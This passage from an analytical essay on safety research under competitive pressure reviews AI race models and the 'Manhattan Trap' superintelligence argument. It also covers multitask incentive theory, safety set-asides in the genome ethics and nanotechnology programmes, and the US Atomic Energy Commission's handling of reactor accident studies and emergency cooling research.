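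If the companies instead kept racing but each devoted 25 per cent of its computing to safety, up from 5 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54 per cent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The figures are therefore illustrations rather than forecasts, and the differences between them matter more than their exact values. In this model, devoting more computing to safety reduces the risk much less if nobody controls the pace, and one company slowing down alone achieves far less than a rule that binds them all. A government can impose such a rule on companies at home, but it needs an agreement with other governments to bind companies abroad.

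### When safer technology leads to more risk

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so a state's chance of winning depends on its lead in performance and on how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.2 gives it a 55 per cent chance if decisiveness is 1 and a 98 per cent chance if decisiveness is 20. A state gains more from reducing safety effort when the race is more decisive, so decisive races are usually more dangerous.

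This changes the finding about information. Public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. In less decisive races, public knowledge is safer because some states discover that they are far apart in capability and compete less. Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The more the loser's precautions matter, the more dangerous the race becomes, since each side can rely on the other to be careful.

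These models leave out time. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can wait and learn. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version of a technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or hold off. Safety research makes each version less dangerous, but it can also lead states to use versions they would otherwise have avoided.

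In one example, enmity is 0.3 and the weaker version of the technology carries a 5 per cent risk of disaster each time a state deploys it. Both states avoid the most powerful version if its risk is above about 20 per cent and always deploy it if the risk is below about 17 per cent. Research that cut this risk from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore lead a state to swap a 5 per cent risk for a 16 per cent one. A much larger reduction would lower the total danger. Bitter rivals are likely to be using their riskiest technology already, so making it safer is more likely to help them.

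Stafford and colleagues also find that a tie can be less dangerous than a gap, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model a narrow lead is always dangerous. When enmity is high and the trailing state has a realistic chance of winning, it may gamble on technology it does not understand. If it caught up, it could get the same performance more safely. When enmity is moderate, or the trailing state is too weak to win even by skimping on safety, catching up makes the race more dangerous. Higher enmity never makes the race safer in this model.

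Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a related model by Trager, Dafoe and others in which competitors trade safety against performance. Competitors who already push performance as far as they can cannot turn a safety improvement into more performance, so the improvement always reduces risk. More cautious competitors can respond by increasing performance, which may cancel the entire safety benefit. Modeling Cooperation, which built the app, adds that safety improvements raise total risk only under restrictive assumptions, and that this is "highly unlikely to apply in practice". Dafoe has also warned that one can often get a counter-intuitive result from such models. Rivalry probably wastes some of the benefit of safety research, but this gives a programme director little reason to stop the research.

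A government that is ahead can also persuade a laggard to give up one kind of technology by offering to share other discoveries. Stafford and Trager (2022) modelled this bargain in *The IAEA Solution*. When the prize for coming first is large, the bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps to oversee a similar exchange, in which states forgo nuclear weapons and get help with civilian nuclear power.

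Experiments have so far tested only part of this theory. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more but raised their own chance of a setback at the end. The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

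The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but they were not. A player's general appetite for risk did not predict their choices either. In unplanned analyses, people were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. The effect of falling behind is less certain than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being ahead made a player more careful, but the result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113).

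The experiment did not test the formula s = lead/e, because setbacks hurt only the player who had taken the risk and the design did not vary how much players minded losing. A direct test would make disasters hit both players, vary what each loses when the other wins safely, and check whether the leading player becomes more careful as the lead grows. In real programmes, the closest equivalent is to check whether safety staffing changes after news about a rival.

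### "The Manhattan Trap"

The models above assume that the teams will race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) question that assumption for states that want superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The case for a US crash programme assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that they are reasons not to race.

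If the advantage is decisive, a rival has good reason to attack the data centres or steal the technology before the project finishes. An advantage that large also requires a very sudden jump in capability, which leaves little time to work out how to control the system. The few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their own legislature, courts and voters, so a democracy that won the race could stop being a democracy.

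Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. Each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would do better to race whatever the other did. If a state believes its rival will hold back with probability p, its expected payoff is 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing. Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent, so with these payoffs even a weak inspection system would provide enough trust.

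The threshold is low because the reward for mutual restraint, 10, is much larger than the other payoffs, and that number is only illustrative. Another example in the same paper gives a much higher threshold. In it, a state is 90 per cent sure that it can control superintelligence, and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the state does not. The state considers losing control and letting China win equally disastrous. Building gives it a 90 per cent chance of avoiding disaster and abstaining gives it 80 per cent, so it builds. It would abstain only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would do the same.

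Katzke and Futerman can reply that the example leaves out war and the loss of democracy. If those added 30 percentage points to the danger of building, the state would need to be only 60 per cent sure of China's restraint. The strength of their argument therefore depends on how likely leaders think these dangers are, and supporters of a crash programme generally think them less likely than critics do.

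Inspection is another weak point, because inspectors who can see enough to confirm that a rival is complying may also see military secrets. Political scientists have blamed this trade-off for the rarity of arms control treaties. Katzke and Futerman answer that a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which satellites can spot without revealing much else. They concede in a footnote that detection would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far less computing power.

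The argument also treats a state as a single actor with one interest. Concentrated power is a danger to a democracy, but it may appeal to the officials who would hold it. It can therefore be rational for them to start a race even if doing so is irrational for their country.

Other authors have developed this argument. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which draws on Katzke and Futerman, adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could push countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. These arguments do not apply to state AI programmes in general. A government that funds AI for medicine or materials science is not obviously threatening anyone's survival, and Katzke and Futerman distinguish a general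 technological lead from a race to superintelligence.

### Rewarding what the sponsor can see

According to the race model, the news that Germany was nowhere near a bomb should have allowed the Manhattan Project to be almost completely cautious. The project did not slow down, partly because of the war with Japan. Another possible reason is that General Groves and his managers still had deadlines, and their superiors could see whether they met them.

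Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who have several tasks, some much easier to measure than others. If an employer rewards only the measurable tasks, workers shift their effort to those tasks. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for instance, may spend less time encouraging curiosity and original thinking, which the tests do not measure.

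The same thing can happen to a laboratory director who has 100 staff to divide between technical milestones and safety research. Suppose each kind of work has diminishing returns, so its output is the square root of the number of people doing it. The director cares equally about both and assigns 50 people to each. Her ministry can count milestones but cannot tell good safety research from bad, so it ties her bonus and next year's budget to the milestones, which makes them matter two or three times as much to her as before.

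She will move people until one more person would add equally to both kinds of work, as she now values them:

| Weight of milestones to the director | Staff on milestones | Staff on safety research | Milestone output | Safety research output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 9.5 | 3.2 |

When the weight triples, the ministry sees milestone output rise by a third. Safety research output falls by more than half, but the ministry cannot see this. If the ministry values both kinds of work equally, the change leaves it worse off, because combined output drops from 14.1 to 12.6. The director cares as much about safety in the bottom row as in the top one, so appointing a more conscientious director would not necessarily solve the problem.

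The example assumes that both kinds of work draw on the same limited staff, but a bonus might also make people work harder. If doubling the weight led the laboratory's staff to do the work of 120 people, the director would put the equivalent of 96 on milestones and 24 on safety research, and combined output would rise to 14.7. The ministry would be better off by its own standard even though safety research had lost half its people. The shift would be smaller if safety specialists could not do milestone work, and it might reverse if safety research helped the laboratory meet its milestones, as health physics did in Chicago by keeping scarce scientists fit to work.

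In Holmström and Milgrom's model, an employer who cannot measure an important task may do better to weaken the rewards for the tasks it can measure, or even to pay a flat salary. It can also assign the hard-to-measure work to people who have no measurable tasks to draw them away from it. If 50 of the director's staff belonged to a separate safety group that she could not reassign, the size of her bonus would not change the even split. Trying to measure safety research can backfire, because a ministry that counts safety reports may get a larger number of shorter reports.

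The political scientist James Q. Wilson explained in *Bureaucracy* (1989) why government agencies are especially prone to this problem. He classified agencies by whether managers can observe what their staff do and whether they can observe the results. Managers at a tax office can see both the returns their clerks process and the money they bring in. Wilson expected managers who can see the work but not its results to supervise procedure, because that is all they can check. He also noticed that work with measurable results tends to displace other work.

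The results of safety research are usually invisible in this way, because its main purpose is to prevent accidents. If research halved a programme's yearly chance of a serious accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, the programme's chance of going ten years without one would rise from 82 per cent to 90 per cent. A sponsor who sees ten years without an accident therefore learns almost nothing about whether the research worked.

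But the sponsor can check whether engineers ran the required tests and signed the forms, so Wilson's argument suggests that a programme under pressure will keep its compliance work and lose its research. Nobody would then look for faults in the rules themselves, such as the one in the oxidation limit for reactor fuel.

Staffing records could help to show whether this happens in practice. If sponsors started tying money to milestones at some laboratories but not others, researchers could compare how many people and how much test time each laboratory gave to safety research before and after the change. If safety research held up equally well in both groups, that would be evidence against the multitask model. Rivalry would be the better explanation if safety research shrank only when a competitor came close, whatever the sponsor paid for.

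The two causes can be hard to separate, because governments often set milestones to beat a rival. The most informative programmes are those in which the schedule remained after the rival disappeared, as at Los Alamos in the summer of 1945 and at NASA, whose managers were still under schedule pressure long after the race to the Moon ended.

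## Reserving a share of the budget: genome research and nanotechnology

In the multitask model, a laboratory director moved people out of safety research because her ministry could not see what they achieved. A set-aside limits her ability to do this by reserving a share of the budget that she may spend only on safety research.

Somebody has to set both the share and the total it applies to. Five per cent of a $1 billion programme is $50 million, but if the rule covers only the $300 million spent on grants to universities, it is $15 million. The agency that runs the programme often decides which projects count towards the share. Officials or expert panels then choose who gets the money. A set-aside does not by itself oblige anyone to act on the results, so whether anyone does depends on another rule or on the manager's goodwill.

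The main alternatives to a set-aside are a separate appropriation line, for which the legislature sets a sum each year, and leaving the choice to the manager. If the $1 billion programme loses 30 per cent of its money, a 5 per cent set-aside falls from $50 million to $35 million. A separate line can stay at $50 million, but its supporters must defend it every year, and legislators can abolish it without touching the rest of the programme. If the manager decides, the multitask model suggests that safety research will lose more than 30 per cent. In a growing programme, the set-aside grows automatically, even if there are too few good proposals to spend it on.

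A set-aside also gives managers a reason to relabel existing work. A manager who needs to show $50 million of safety research and has only $20 million can fund more, or can find another $30 million worth of existing projects that sound like safety research. Relabelling is cheaper and does not delay anything.

### The genome ethics programme

The Human Genome Project ran from 1990 to 2003 and worked out the sequence of human DNA. In the United States, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy led it. Reading DNA in a laboratory endangers almost nobody, but people can misuse the results. A healthy thirty-year-old can learn from a test that she will develop Huntington's disease, an incurable and fatal brain disorder. An employer who learned the result might refuse to hire her, and an insurer might refuse to cover her.

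The genome programme paid for research on social harms, which is only analogous to technical safety research. Congress can forbid insurers to use genetic test results without changing the sequencing machines, but a finding about brittle fuel cladding helps only if someone changes the reactor or how operators run it. The programme is therefore good evidence on whether a set-aside protects money and builds a research field, but weaker evidence on whether researchers can change a design.

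In October 1988 James Watson, the Human Genome Project's first director at NIH, told a press conference that part of the budget would go to studying the project's effects on society. *Adapt or perish?* describes the announcement as sudden and unexpected. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) traces what followed. NIH's share began at 3 per cent and reached 5 per cent in 1991. The Department of Energy had no such plan until 1989, when Senator Al Gore challenged one of its officials at a hearing and the department then committed 3 per cent. In 1993 Congress made NIH's practice law, requiring it to spend "not less than 5 percent".

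Watson's motives were at least partly defensive. "It kept us from being attacked," he said of the programme, according to *Grand Challenges in Global Health*. Lori Andrews, a law professor who later chaired the programme's advisory group, recalled him saying that he had wanted "a group that would talk and talk and never get anything done". Andrews had resigned in protest before she reported this, so she was not a neutral witness, but her account is consistent with his own remark. Once Congress had set a minimum share by law, the money no longer depended on what Watson or his successors thought of ethics research.

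The 1990 call for proposals covered nine topics, including fairness in insurance and employment, privacy, testing for diseases that doctors cannot treat, patents, and the history of eugenics. By September 1991 NIH had funded 25 research grants and ten conferences. The set-aside had made NIH the largest public funder of bioethics research in the world. By the end of the 1999 financial year, NIH had spent more than $58 million on this work, and the Department of Energy had spent $18.2 million.

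NIH has kept to the minimum share since then. Its spending on the programme rose from $1.57 million in 1990 to about $22 million in 2020, of which about $4 million went on training new researchers. From 2018 to 2021 the programme received between 5.1 and 5.4 per cent of the genome institute's budget for research at outside institutions. Its share of the institute's total spending, which includes the institute's own laboratories, was lower.

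The Department of Energy took part in the same project, but no law set a minimum for its ethics spending. Reviewers found in 2000 that only one person was running its ethics programme, which the department eventually closed. The lack of a legal minimum may not fully explain the closure, because the department also moved away from human genetics after the project ended, leaving the programme with less to study.

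### The dispute of 1996

The programme's advisers were less secure than its money. In 1990 the two agencies had set up a working group of outside experts. The group steered the grants, formed task forces on insurance and privacy, and drafted policy options. Early in 1996 Francis Collins, who had succeeded Watson, vetoed its plan for an anthology on behavioural genetics. Andrews, who chaired the group, resigned. She complained that Collins's centre interfered with the group's budget and public positions, and that he had added a genome scientist as a voting member without the group's approval. Collins denied silencing anyone, but accepted "some limits to its autonomy because it is not a free-standing commission".

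The sociologist Troy Duster, who took over temporarily, wanted the group to be independent of the centre. He also asked why 95 per cent of the money should go to mapping and sequencing and only 5 per cent to the social consequences, and suggested an even split.

Collins and his counterpart at the Department of Energy then commissioned a review. In December 1996 the reviewers concluded that the group's mandate was too broad for any single body, and recommended a separate committee on genetics policy under the health secretary. The remaining members resigned. The advisers who replaced them mostly analysed grants and suggested research priorities.

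Dolan and colleagues leave open whether Collins meant to curb the group. On a more generous reading, the review moved policy work closer to policymakers, since the health secretary set up an advisory committee on genetic testing in 1998. Throughout the dispute, the law required NIH to spend the money, but it left the working group dependent on the official whose project the group was examining.

### Did the research change the law?

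The programme's best-known claim to influence is the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008. The Act bars health insurers from using genetic information to refuse cover or set premiums, and bars most employers from using it in hiring or firing. It does not apply to life, disability or long-term care insurance.

Dolan and colleagues count the Act among the programme's concrete results. Several earlier steps led to it. In the early 1990s the working group's insurance task force sent its recommendations to Hillary Clinton's task force on health care reform. The Clinton bill failed, but a 1996 law stopped many health plans from treating a genetic predisposition as a pre-existing condition, and an executive order later protected federal employees. The programme's research also contributed to a government report that became part of the evidence in the case where the Supreme Court ruled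 against the company Myriad Genetics on patenting human genes.

It is hard to know how much of this would have happened anyway. Patient groups campaigned for the 2008 law, and Representative Louise Slaughter had introduced a version of it in 1995. Genome scientists wanted it too, because people who feared losing their insurance might refuse to give DNA for research. Collins, the project's director, also argued for it, so the researchers had his support when their findings suited the project. The vetoed anthology, on a politically awkward subject, suggests that work that did not suit the project could be blocked, though one case is weak evidence.

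Observers in the 1990s disagreed about the programme's influence. Hoke reported in *Genome Project Ethics Office Is Achieving New Prominence In National Policy Debates* that this influence was growing among decision-makers. Benowitz reported in *Scientists Struggling With Concerns Raised By Genome Project Progress* that Paul Billings of Stanford thought the programme had fallen short in creating a "regulatory arena". The more favourable account by Dolan and colleagues comes partly from staff of a centre the programme funds.

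### Counting risk research in nanotechnology

The US government set up the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2001 to coordinate research on materials and devices between about 1 and 100 billionths of a metre in size. A substance can behave differently at that scale than it does in bulk. Some particles are small enough to enter cells, and carbon nanotubes have inflamed the lungs of laboratory animals. Toxicologists can measure these physical hazards, so research on them is closer to reactor safety research than genome ethics is.

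The initiative has no money of its own and no set-aside for risk research. According to *Nanotechnology* (2008), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, each agency chooses and pays for its own projects. The initiative adds up the spending they report. Its working group on environmental and health risks cannot order an agency to study anything. For 2006 the agencies reported spending $37.7 million on risk research, about 3 per cent of the $1.3 billion they spent on nanotechnology.

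Officials at first put risk research at about $100 million a year. When critics objected that much of it had little to do with risk, they applied a stricter definition and arrived at $38.5 million, but did not publish a list of projects. In *Nanotechnology* (2006), Andrew Maynard therefore compared that figure with an inventory that his own organisation, the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, had compiled from information the agencies held. He found $30.6 million of research with any relevance to risk and $10.8 million that was highly relevant, meaning it dealt specifically with the dangers of engineered nanomaterials. The National Science Foundation, which pays mostly for basic research, accounted for more than three-quarters of the gap between $38.5 million and $10.8 million. It had claimed $24 million, of which Maynard judged $2.5 million highly relevant.

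The comparison is rough because the two counts covered slightly different periods and some agencies gave Maynard's organisation little information. He was also arguing for a larger budget. GAO had no such stake, and it found a smaller problem of the same kind. Its staff read the descriptions of 119 projects that five agencies had reported for 2006, and discussed the doubtful ones with officials. They concluded that 22 projects, worth about $7 million, were not mainly about the risks of nanotechnology. Many were about how nanotechnology could clean up pollution or detect dangerous chemicals. Like using AI to make reactors safer, this is research on what a technology can do about other hazards.

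The reporting system had no suitable category for these projects, and officials told GAO's auditors that they had picked the closest one. Nobody had told them how to divide a project that served two purposes. GAO did not accuse anyone of cheating but recommended better guidance, and the White House science office broadly agreed with its findings. In a later audit, GAO found that 18 per cent of the 2010 projects it reviewed were still not clearly about risk, almost the same proportion as in 2006.

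In 2008 the National Nanotechnology Initiative published a strategy for risk research with a summary of its current projects. Maynard (2008), in *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008*, told a House committee that only 62 of the 246 projects listed were highly relevant. He also found relevant projects that the officials had missed, so their list was too long and too short at once. By then there were at least five estimates for 2006:

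| Estimate for 2006 | Amount | Share of $1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All projects in the initiative's strategy | $68 million | 5.2% |
| Risk research in the initiative's yearly report | $37.7 million | 2.9% |
| The same, without the projects GAO rejected | about $31 million | 2.4% |
| Highly relevant projects in Maynard's full inventory | $20.4 million | 1.6% |
| Highly relevant projects in the initiative's strategy, by Maynard's count | $12.8 million | 1.0% |

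The agencies would already have met a 5 per cent floor on the first estimate, but would have had to spend five times as much to meet it on the last. Anyone who calls for a fixed share of AI research money to go to safety must settle the same problem of definition.

The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reviewed the strategy in December 2008. Its committee found that the document catalogued existing research but lacked clear goals, a plan for reaching them and a way to measure progress. It also thought the initiative had overstated how much of the research dealt with risk. In 2012 another Council committee wrote its own strategy and called for core funding of about $120 million a year.

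### Proposals for a floor, and the 2026 budget

The bill on which Maynard testified in April 2008 would have put one coordinator in charge of risk research and, by his account, reserved at least 10 per cent of the initiative's budget for it. That would have been about $130 million at the 2006 level of spending. Maynard wanted at least $50 million a year to go to urgent questions from regulators and industry, and the rest to exploratory research. He had worked out the $50 million from a list of research needs but gave no similar calculation for the rest. The House passed the bill in June 2008 and a successor in February 2009. The Senate passed neither, and the initiative still has no legal minimum for spending on risk research.

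Reported risk research grew anyway. It reached $90 million in 2010, about 5 per cent of the total, at a time when Congress, auditors and outside critics were all watching it. The weakness of relying on such attention showed later. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026) gives spending on "responsible development", the category that covers risk research:

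| Year | Whole initiative | Responsible development | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2,248.3 million | $53.9 million | 2.4% |
| 2025 (estimate) | $2,122.4 million | $49.1 million | 2.3% |
| 2026 (president's request) | $1,449.1 million | $15.5 million | 1.1% |

The request would cut the whole initiative by 32 per cent from the 2025 estimate, and responsible development by 68 per cent. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which studies dangers to workers, would go from $8 million to nothing. The Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, would get more for nanotechnology. These are requests, and Congress decides what agencies receive. The responsible development category is not identical to the one officials used in 2010. Even so, by the survival test, this research ranks below the rest of the initiative in the request. A 5 per cent floor would have required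 about $72 million.

The law required agencies with large research budgets to reserve a share for small businesses. In 2023, small companies received $230.5 million in nanotechnology awards through two of these set-aside programmes, more than four times what the agencies spent on responsible development in 2024.

### Relevance, timing and power

Genuine risk research can still address the wrong risk. In 2006 Maynard counted 24 federal projects on what nanomaterials do to the lungs and none on what they do to the gut, although companies were already selling nanotechnology products for people to eat. Carbon-based materials received about 80 per cent of the risk money for the six materials he compared, but accounted for only about a third of the products. Silver was in almost as many products and received far less. One could defend the spending on carbon by arguing that the number of products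 is a poor guide to danger, and that carbon nanotubes had already harmed animals' lungs. Maynard wondered whether the emphasis on lungs reflected careful reasoning or a good supply of lung toxicologists. A set-aside cannot settle which risks to study, because it fixes only how much researchers spend, and somebody else still has to choose the questions.

Researchers choose much of what the genome institute's programme studies. In 2020, about two-thirds of its money went to projects that applicants had proposed. Reviewers in 2000 had found very few legal, philosophical or economic studies, and suspected that the standard form of NIH grant was partly to blame. Dolan and colleagues suggest that the institute may also give low priority to work that does not help bring genetics into medicine, and that research critical of genome science may be missing. In the programme's defence, they point out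 that there was almost no literature on the social effects of a new technology before 1990, so officials could not have drawn up a good list of questions.

Other critics complain that researchers who study possible consequences have to speculate, and may exaggerate harms that never occur. Defenders reply that the programmes have created a habit of sceptical scrutiny, which is useful even when a particular prediction fails. This claim is plausible but hard to test.

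A fixed percentage is badly suited to funding early safety research when a programme's budget is growing. Suppose a three-year programme spends $100 million, then $300 million, then $600 million. A 5 per cent set-aside provides $5 million, $15 million and $30 million, so 60 per cent of the safety money arrives in the last year, when design changes cost most. The sponsor could avoid this by guaranteeing a minimum sum for the early years or by reserving a larger share at first.

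The genome programme began at the same time as the genome project. In nanotechnology, by contrast, companies were already selling at least 275 consumer products by 2006, about a third of them meant to be swallowed or put on the skin. Maynard argued that scientists still lacked the information for even a basic risk analysis of the simplest nanomaterials. More money would have helped, but someone would also have needed the authority to delay sales until the results were in.

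The most persistent criticism of the genome programme is that it had no such authority. According to *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that the programme concentrated on social consequences, did too little to steer the research itself, and could not be independent while it was part of the project. In 1992 a House committee recommended an advisory commission, which would have taken some of the programme's grant money. In 2005 the institute's own advisers wrote that a grants programme inside the government could not legally recommend specific policies to Congress or the president.

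Eric Juengst, a bioethicist, called the programme an "un-commission" and saw advantages in that, because any US scholar could compete for its grants and the work continued alongside the science. Dolan and colleagues think it would be a mistake to demand that every such programme show a direct effect on policy. But they want its funders to say who is responsible for turning findings into policy, and would prefer agencies outside NIH to make that policy. *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance* proposes applying the 5 per cent rule to research on altering the climate, but only if the ethics researchers are independent.

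The National Research Council's 2012 committee made a similar argument about nanotechnology. It wanted the people assessing the risks to have separate management and budgets from the people promoting the technology. One interagency subcommittee was responsible for both in the initiative.

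## When one agency builds and polices: the US Atomic Energy Commission

Like the nanotechnology initiative, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted a technology and assessed its risks. But the AEC, which succeeded the Manhattan Project, also had a large budget and the power to license nuclear plants. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required it to encourage a civilian nuclear power industry and to decide whether each new plant was safe enough to run. This duty to both promote and police a technology is called a dual mandate.

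There was a practical case for having one agency both promote and regulate nuclear power. In 1954 nearly everyone who understood reactors worked for the AEC or its contractors, so a separate regulator would have struggled to hire people who could judge a design. But the AEC also made nuclear weapons, and Walker (1992) found in *Containing the Atom* that weapons and promotion took most of its attention and resources. Walker was the official historian of the agency that later took over regulation, and he had full access to the records. The same five commissioners decided both promotional and regulatory questions, and the powerful congressional committee that oversaw them, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, wanted nuclear power to grow.

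The AEC did divide the work below the commissioners. A regulatory staff reviewed licence applications, with advice from an outside panel of experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. Another division developed new reactors and controlled safety research. The regulators had no research budget of their own, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *The Shaw Effect* (2024). If they wanted an experiment, they had to persuade colleagues whose main job was developing reactors.

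The effects of this arrangement are clearest in a long dispute over whether, if a large pipe broke and a reactor lost its cooling water, the emergency water would reach the core before the fuel melted.

### The accident study that stayed in draft

In 1957 scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated for the AEC what a major reactor accident could do. Their report, WASH-740, put the worst case at 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. They guessed that the chance of a major accident was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year. Congress was then considering whether the government should help insure nuclear plants, and passed the Price-Anderson Act, which promised up to $500 million for each accident on top of private insurance.

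The Act covered only plants licensed before August 1967. In 1964 Chet Holifield of the Joint Committee asked the AEC to update the study before it sought to extend the Act. Reactors had grown several times larger, and Brookhaven's new figures were much worse. The estimates included 45,000 deaths, $17 billion in damage, and a release that could contaminate an area the size of Pennsylvania.

AEC officials hoped that a low probability of catastrophe would soften these numbers, so they hired a consulting firm to calculate one. The firm had records of about 1,500 reactor-years of operation without a catastrophe (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). It could say with 95 per cent confidence only that the chance of a catastrophe was at most one in 500 per reactor-year, because even at that rate there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in 1,500 reactor-years. The firm's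 experts believed the real risk was far smaller, but they had too little operating data to prove it.

The AEC now needed a frightening worst case to justify the insurance and a reassuring one to win public acceptance of plants near cities. One commissioner, John Palfrey, told his colleagues that they were treating the risk as small enough to impose on large populations but too large for the manufacturers to bear. He wanted to publish Brookhaven's work. The industry objected, and in June 1965 the AEC told the Joint Committee in a two-page letter that accidents had become less likely but could be "substantially more" damaging than in the 1957 study. Another commissioner persuaded a trade journal not to mention Brookhaven's work. When an opponent of a California plant asked for the report, Palfrey replied that no new report existed.

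Walker concludes that the AEC's commitment to nuclear development compromised its regulation in this case, but he also thinks that scientists lost no vital knowledge, because the new study had the same gaps in data as the old one. The public lost more, because a published report would have prompted people to ask whether anyone had tested the emergency systems. Brookhaven's scientists had told industry representatives that safety in a large plant depended entirely on those systems.

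### Emergency cooling becomes the last defence

Until the mid-1960s, regulators relied on the containment, the steel and concrete building around a reactor, to hold in radioactive material if everything else failed. In 1966 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards began to doubt that the containment would hold. Immediately after shutdown, a reactor's fuel still produces about 7 per cent as much heat as at full power. In the new plants, which were several times the size of the old ones, that heat could be enough to melt the core. The molten fuel might then break through the containment, so protecting the public would depend on emergency cooling.

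The committee drafted a strongly worded letter calling for a vigorous research programme. The commissioners asked it to hold the letter back, partly because they feared the effect on the industry, and offered to set up a task force instead. Half of the task force's twelve members came from industry. In its report, published in October 1967, the task force found existing emergency cooling adequate but admitted that the containment might fail if the cooling did. The AEC's press release did not mention the risk to the containment. The AEC also withdrew the report's number, which made copies harder to find.

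Engineers expected the best evidence to come from the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT) reactor in Idaho. Phillips Petroleum, which ran safety research at the Idaho site, had begun the $19.4 million project in 1963. The company planned to break an 18-inch pipe in a small working reactor, withhold the emergency water and study the fuel as it melted. The test was due in the winter of 1968.

The project soon fell behind. Commercial designers switched from steel fuel tubes to zirconium alloy, so Phillips had to change the LOFT design too. In 1967 the AEC decided that the reactor should test emergency cooling instead of an uninterrupted meltdown. This was a sensible response to the new worries, but it meant another redesign. Stricter quality standards then made parts so difficult to manufacture that some suppliers refused to bid. Construction stopped from May 1968 to October 1970.

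### Milton Shaw's priorities

Milton Shaw, who headed the AEC's reactor development division from late 1964, imposed those standards. He had worked for Admiral Hyman Rickover in the Navy's reactor programme and believed that excellent engineering could prevent accidents. He therefore considered detailed research on the course of a meltdown a waste of money. He asked what anyone could learn from the LOFT experiment if an unreliable part spoiled the results. His critics in Idaho replied that a reactor in a remote desert that they meant to put through an accident did not need components fit for a submarine.

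Shaw's main goal was the breeder, a reactor that makes more nuclear fuel than it uses. The commissioners and the Joint Committee wanted it quickly, and President Nixon later endorsed it. At the same time, the cost of the Vietnam War and of new social programmes was squeezing the federal budget. Walker gives these figures for safety research:

| Financial year | Research | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | All reactor safety | about $24 million |
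| 1964 | LOFT | $1.2 million |
| 1966 (estimate) | All reactor safety | $35.4 million |
| 1966 (estimate) | LOFT | $5.2 million |
| 1968–71 | Safety of water-cooled reactors | about $23 million a year |
| 1969 | Breeder safety | $5.2 million |
| 1970 | Breeder safety | $7 million |

In the mid-1960s the AEC spent more than $30 million a year on the safety of water-cooled reactors, the kind that utilities were ordering. That spending fell by about a quarter while orders boomed. The $7 million that Shaw put into breeder safety in 1970 would have made up most of the difference. Breeders needed safety research before anyone built a large one, but no US utility was about to order a commercial breeder, and dozens of large water-cooled plants were already on their way.

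Shaw did not set the total budget for safety research, and the White House budget office, then called the Bureau of the Budget, asked why it should keep growing when the AEC was licensing so many reactors it had judged safe. The Bureau was thus using the licences as an argument against the research that would have shown whether they were justified. Minutes kept by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission record that the AEC safety expert Stephen Hanauer worried that research money was short and that the Bureau doubted the AEC needed to pay for water-reactor safety at all.

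People at the time disagreed about who was to blame for LOFT's delays. Shaw blamed Phillips, and AEC records that Walker cites describe its management as far from adequate. Some Idaho staff suspected Shaw of taking LOFT money for the breeder. Idaho National Laboratory, in its own history, holds him responsible for the delay and reports that officials held back money that Congress had appropriated. Walker thinks the tight budget may not have been the main cause, because the redesign and quality standards also slowed the project. *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?*, an opinion piece in Physics Today, overstates the cuts when it claims that the laboratories' safety research was reduced and later ended, since the AEC was still spending $23 million a year on such research. Regulators complained that the results they needed most kept being delayed.

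### Water that missed the core

To prepare for LOFT, researchers in Idaho had been running smaller tests since 1965 on a model called Semiscale. Its electrically heated core was nine inches long, compared with 12 feet in a power reactor. In November and December 1970 they heated the core, let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept this water out of the core, and about 90 per cent of it flowed out through the break.

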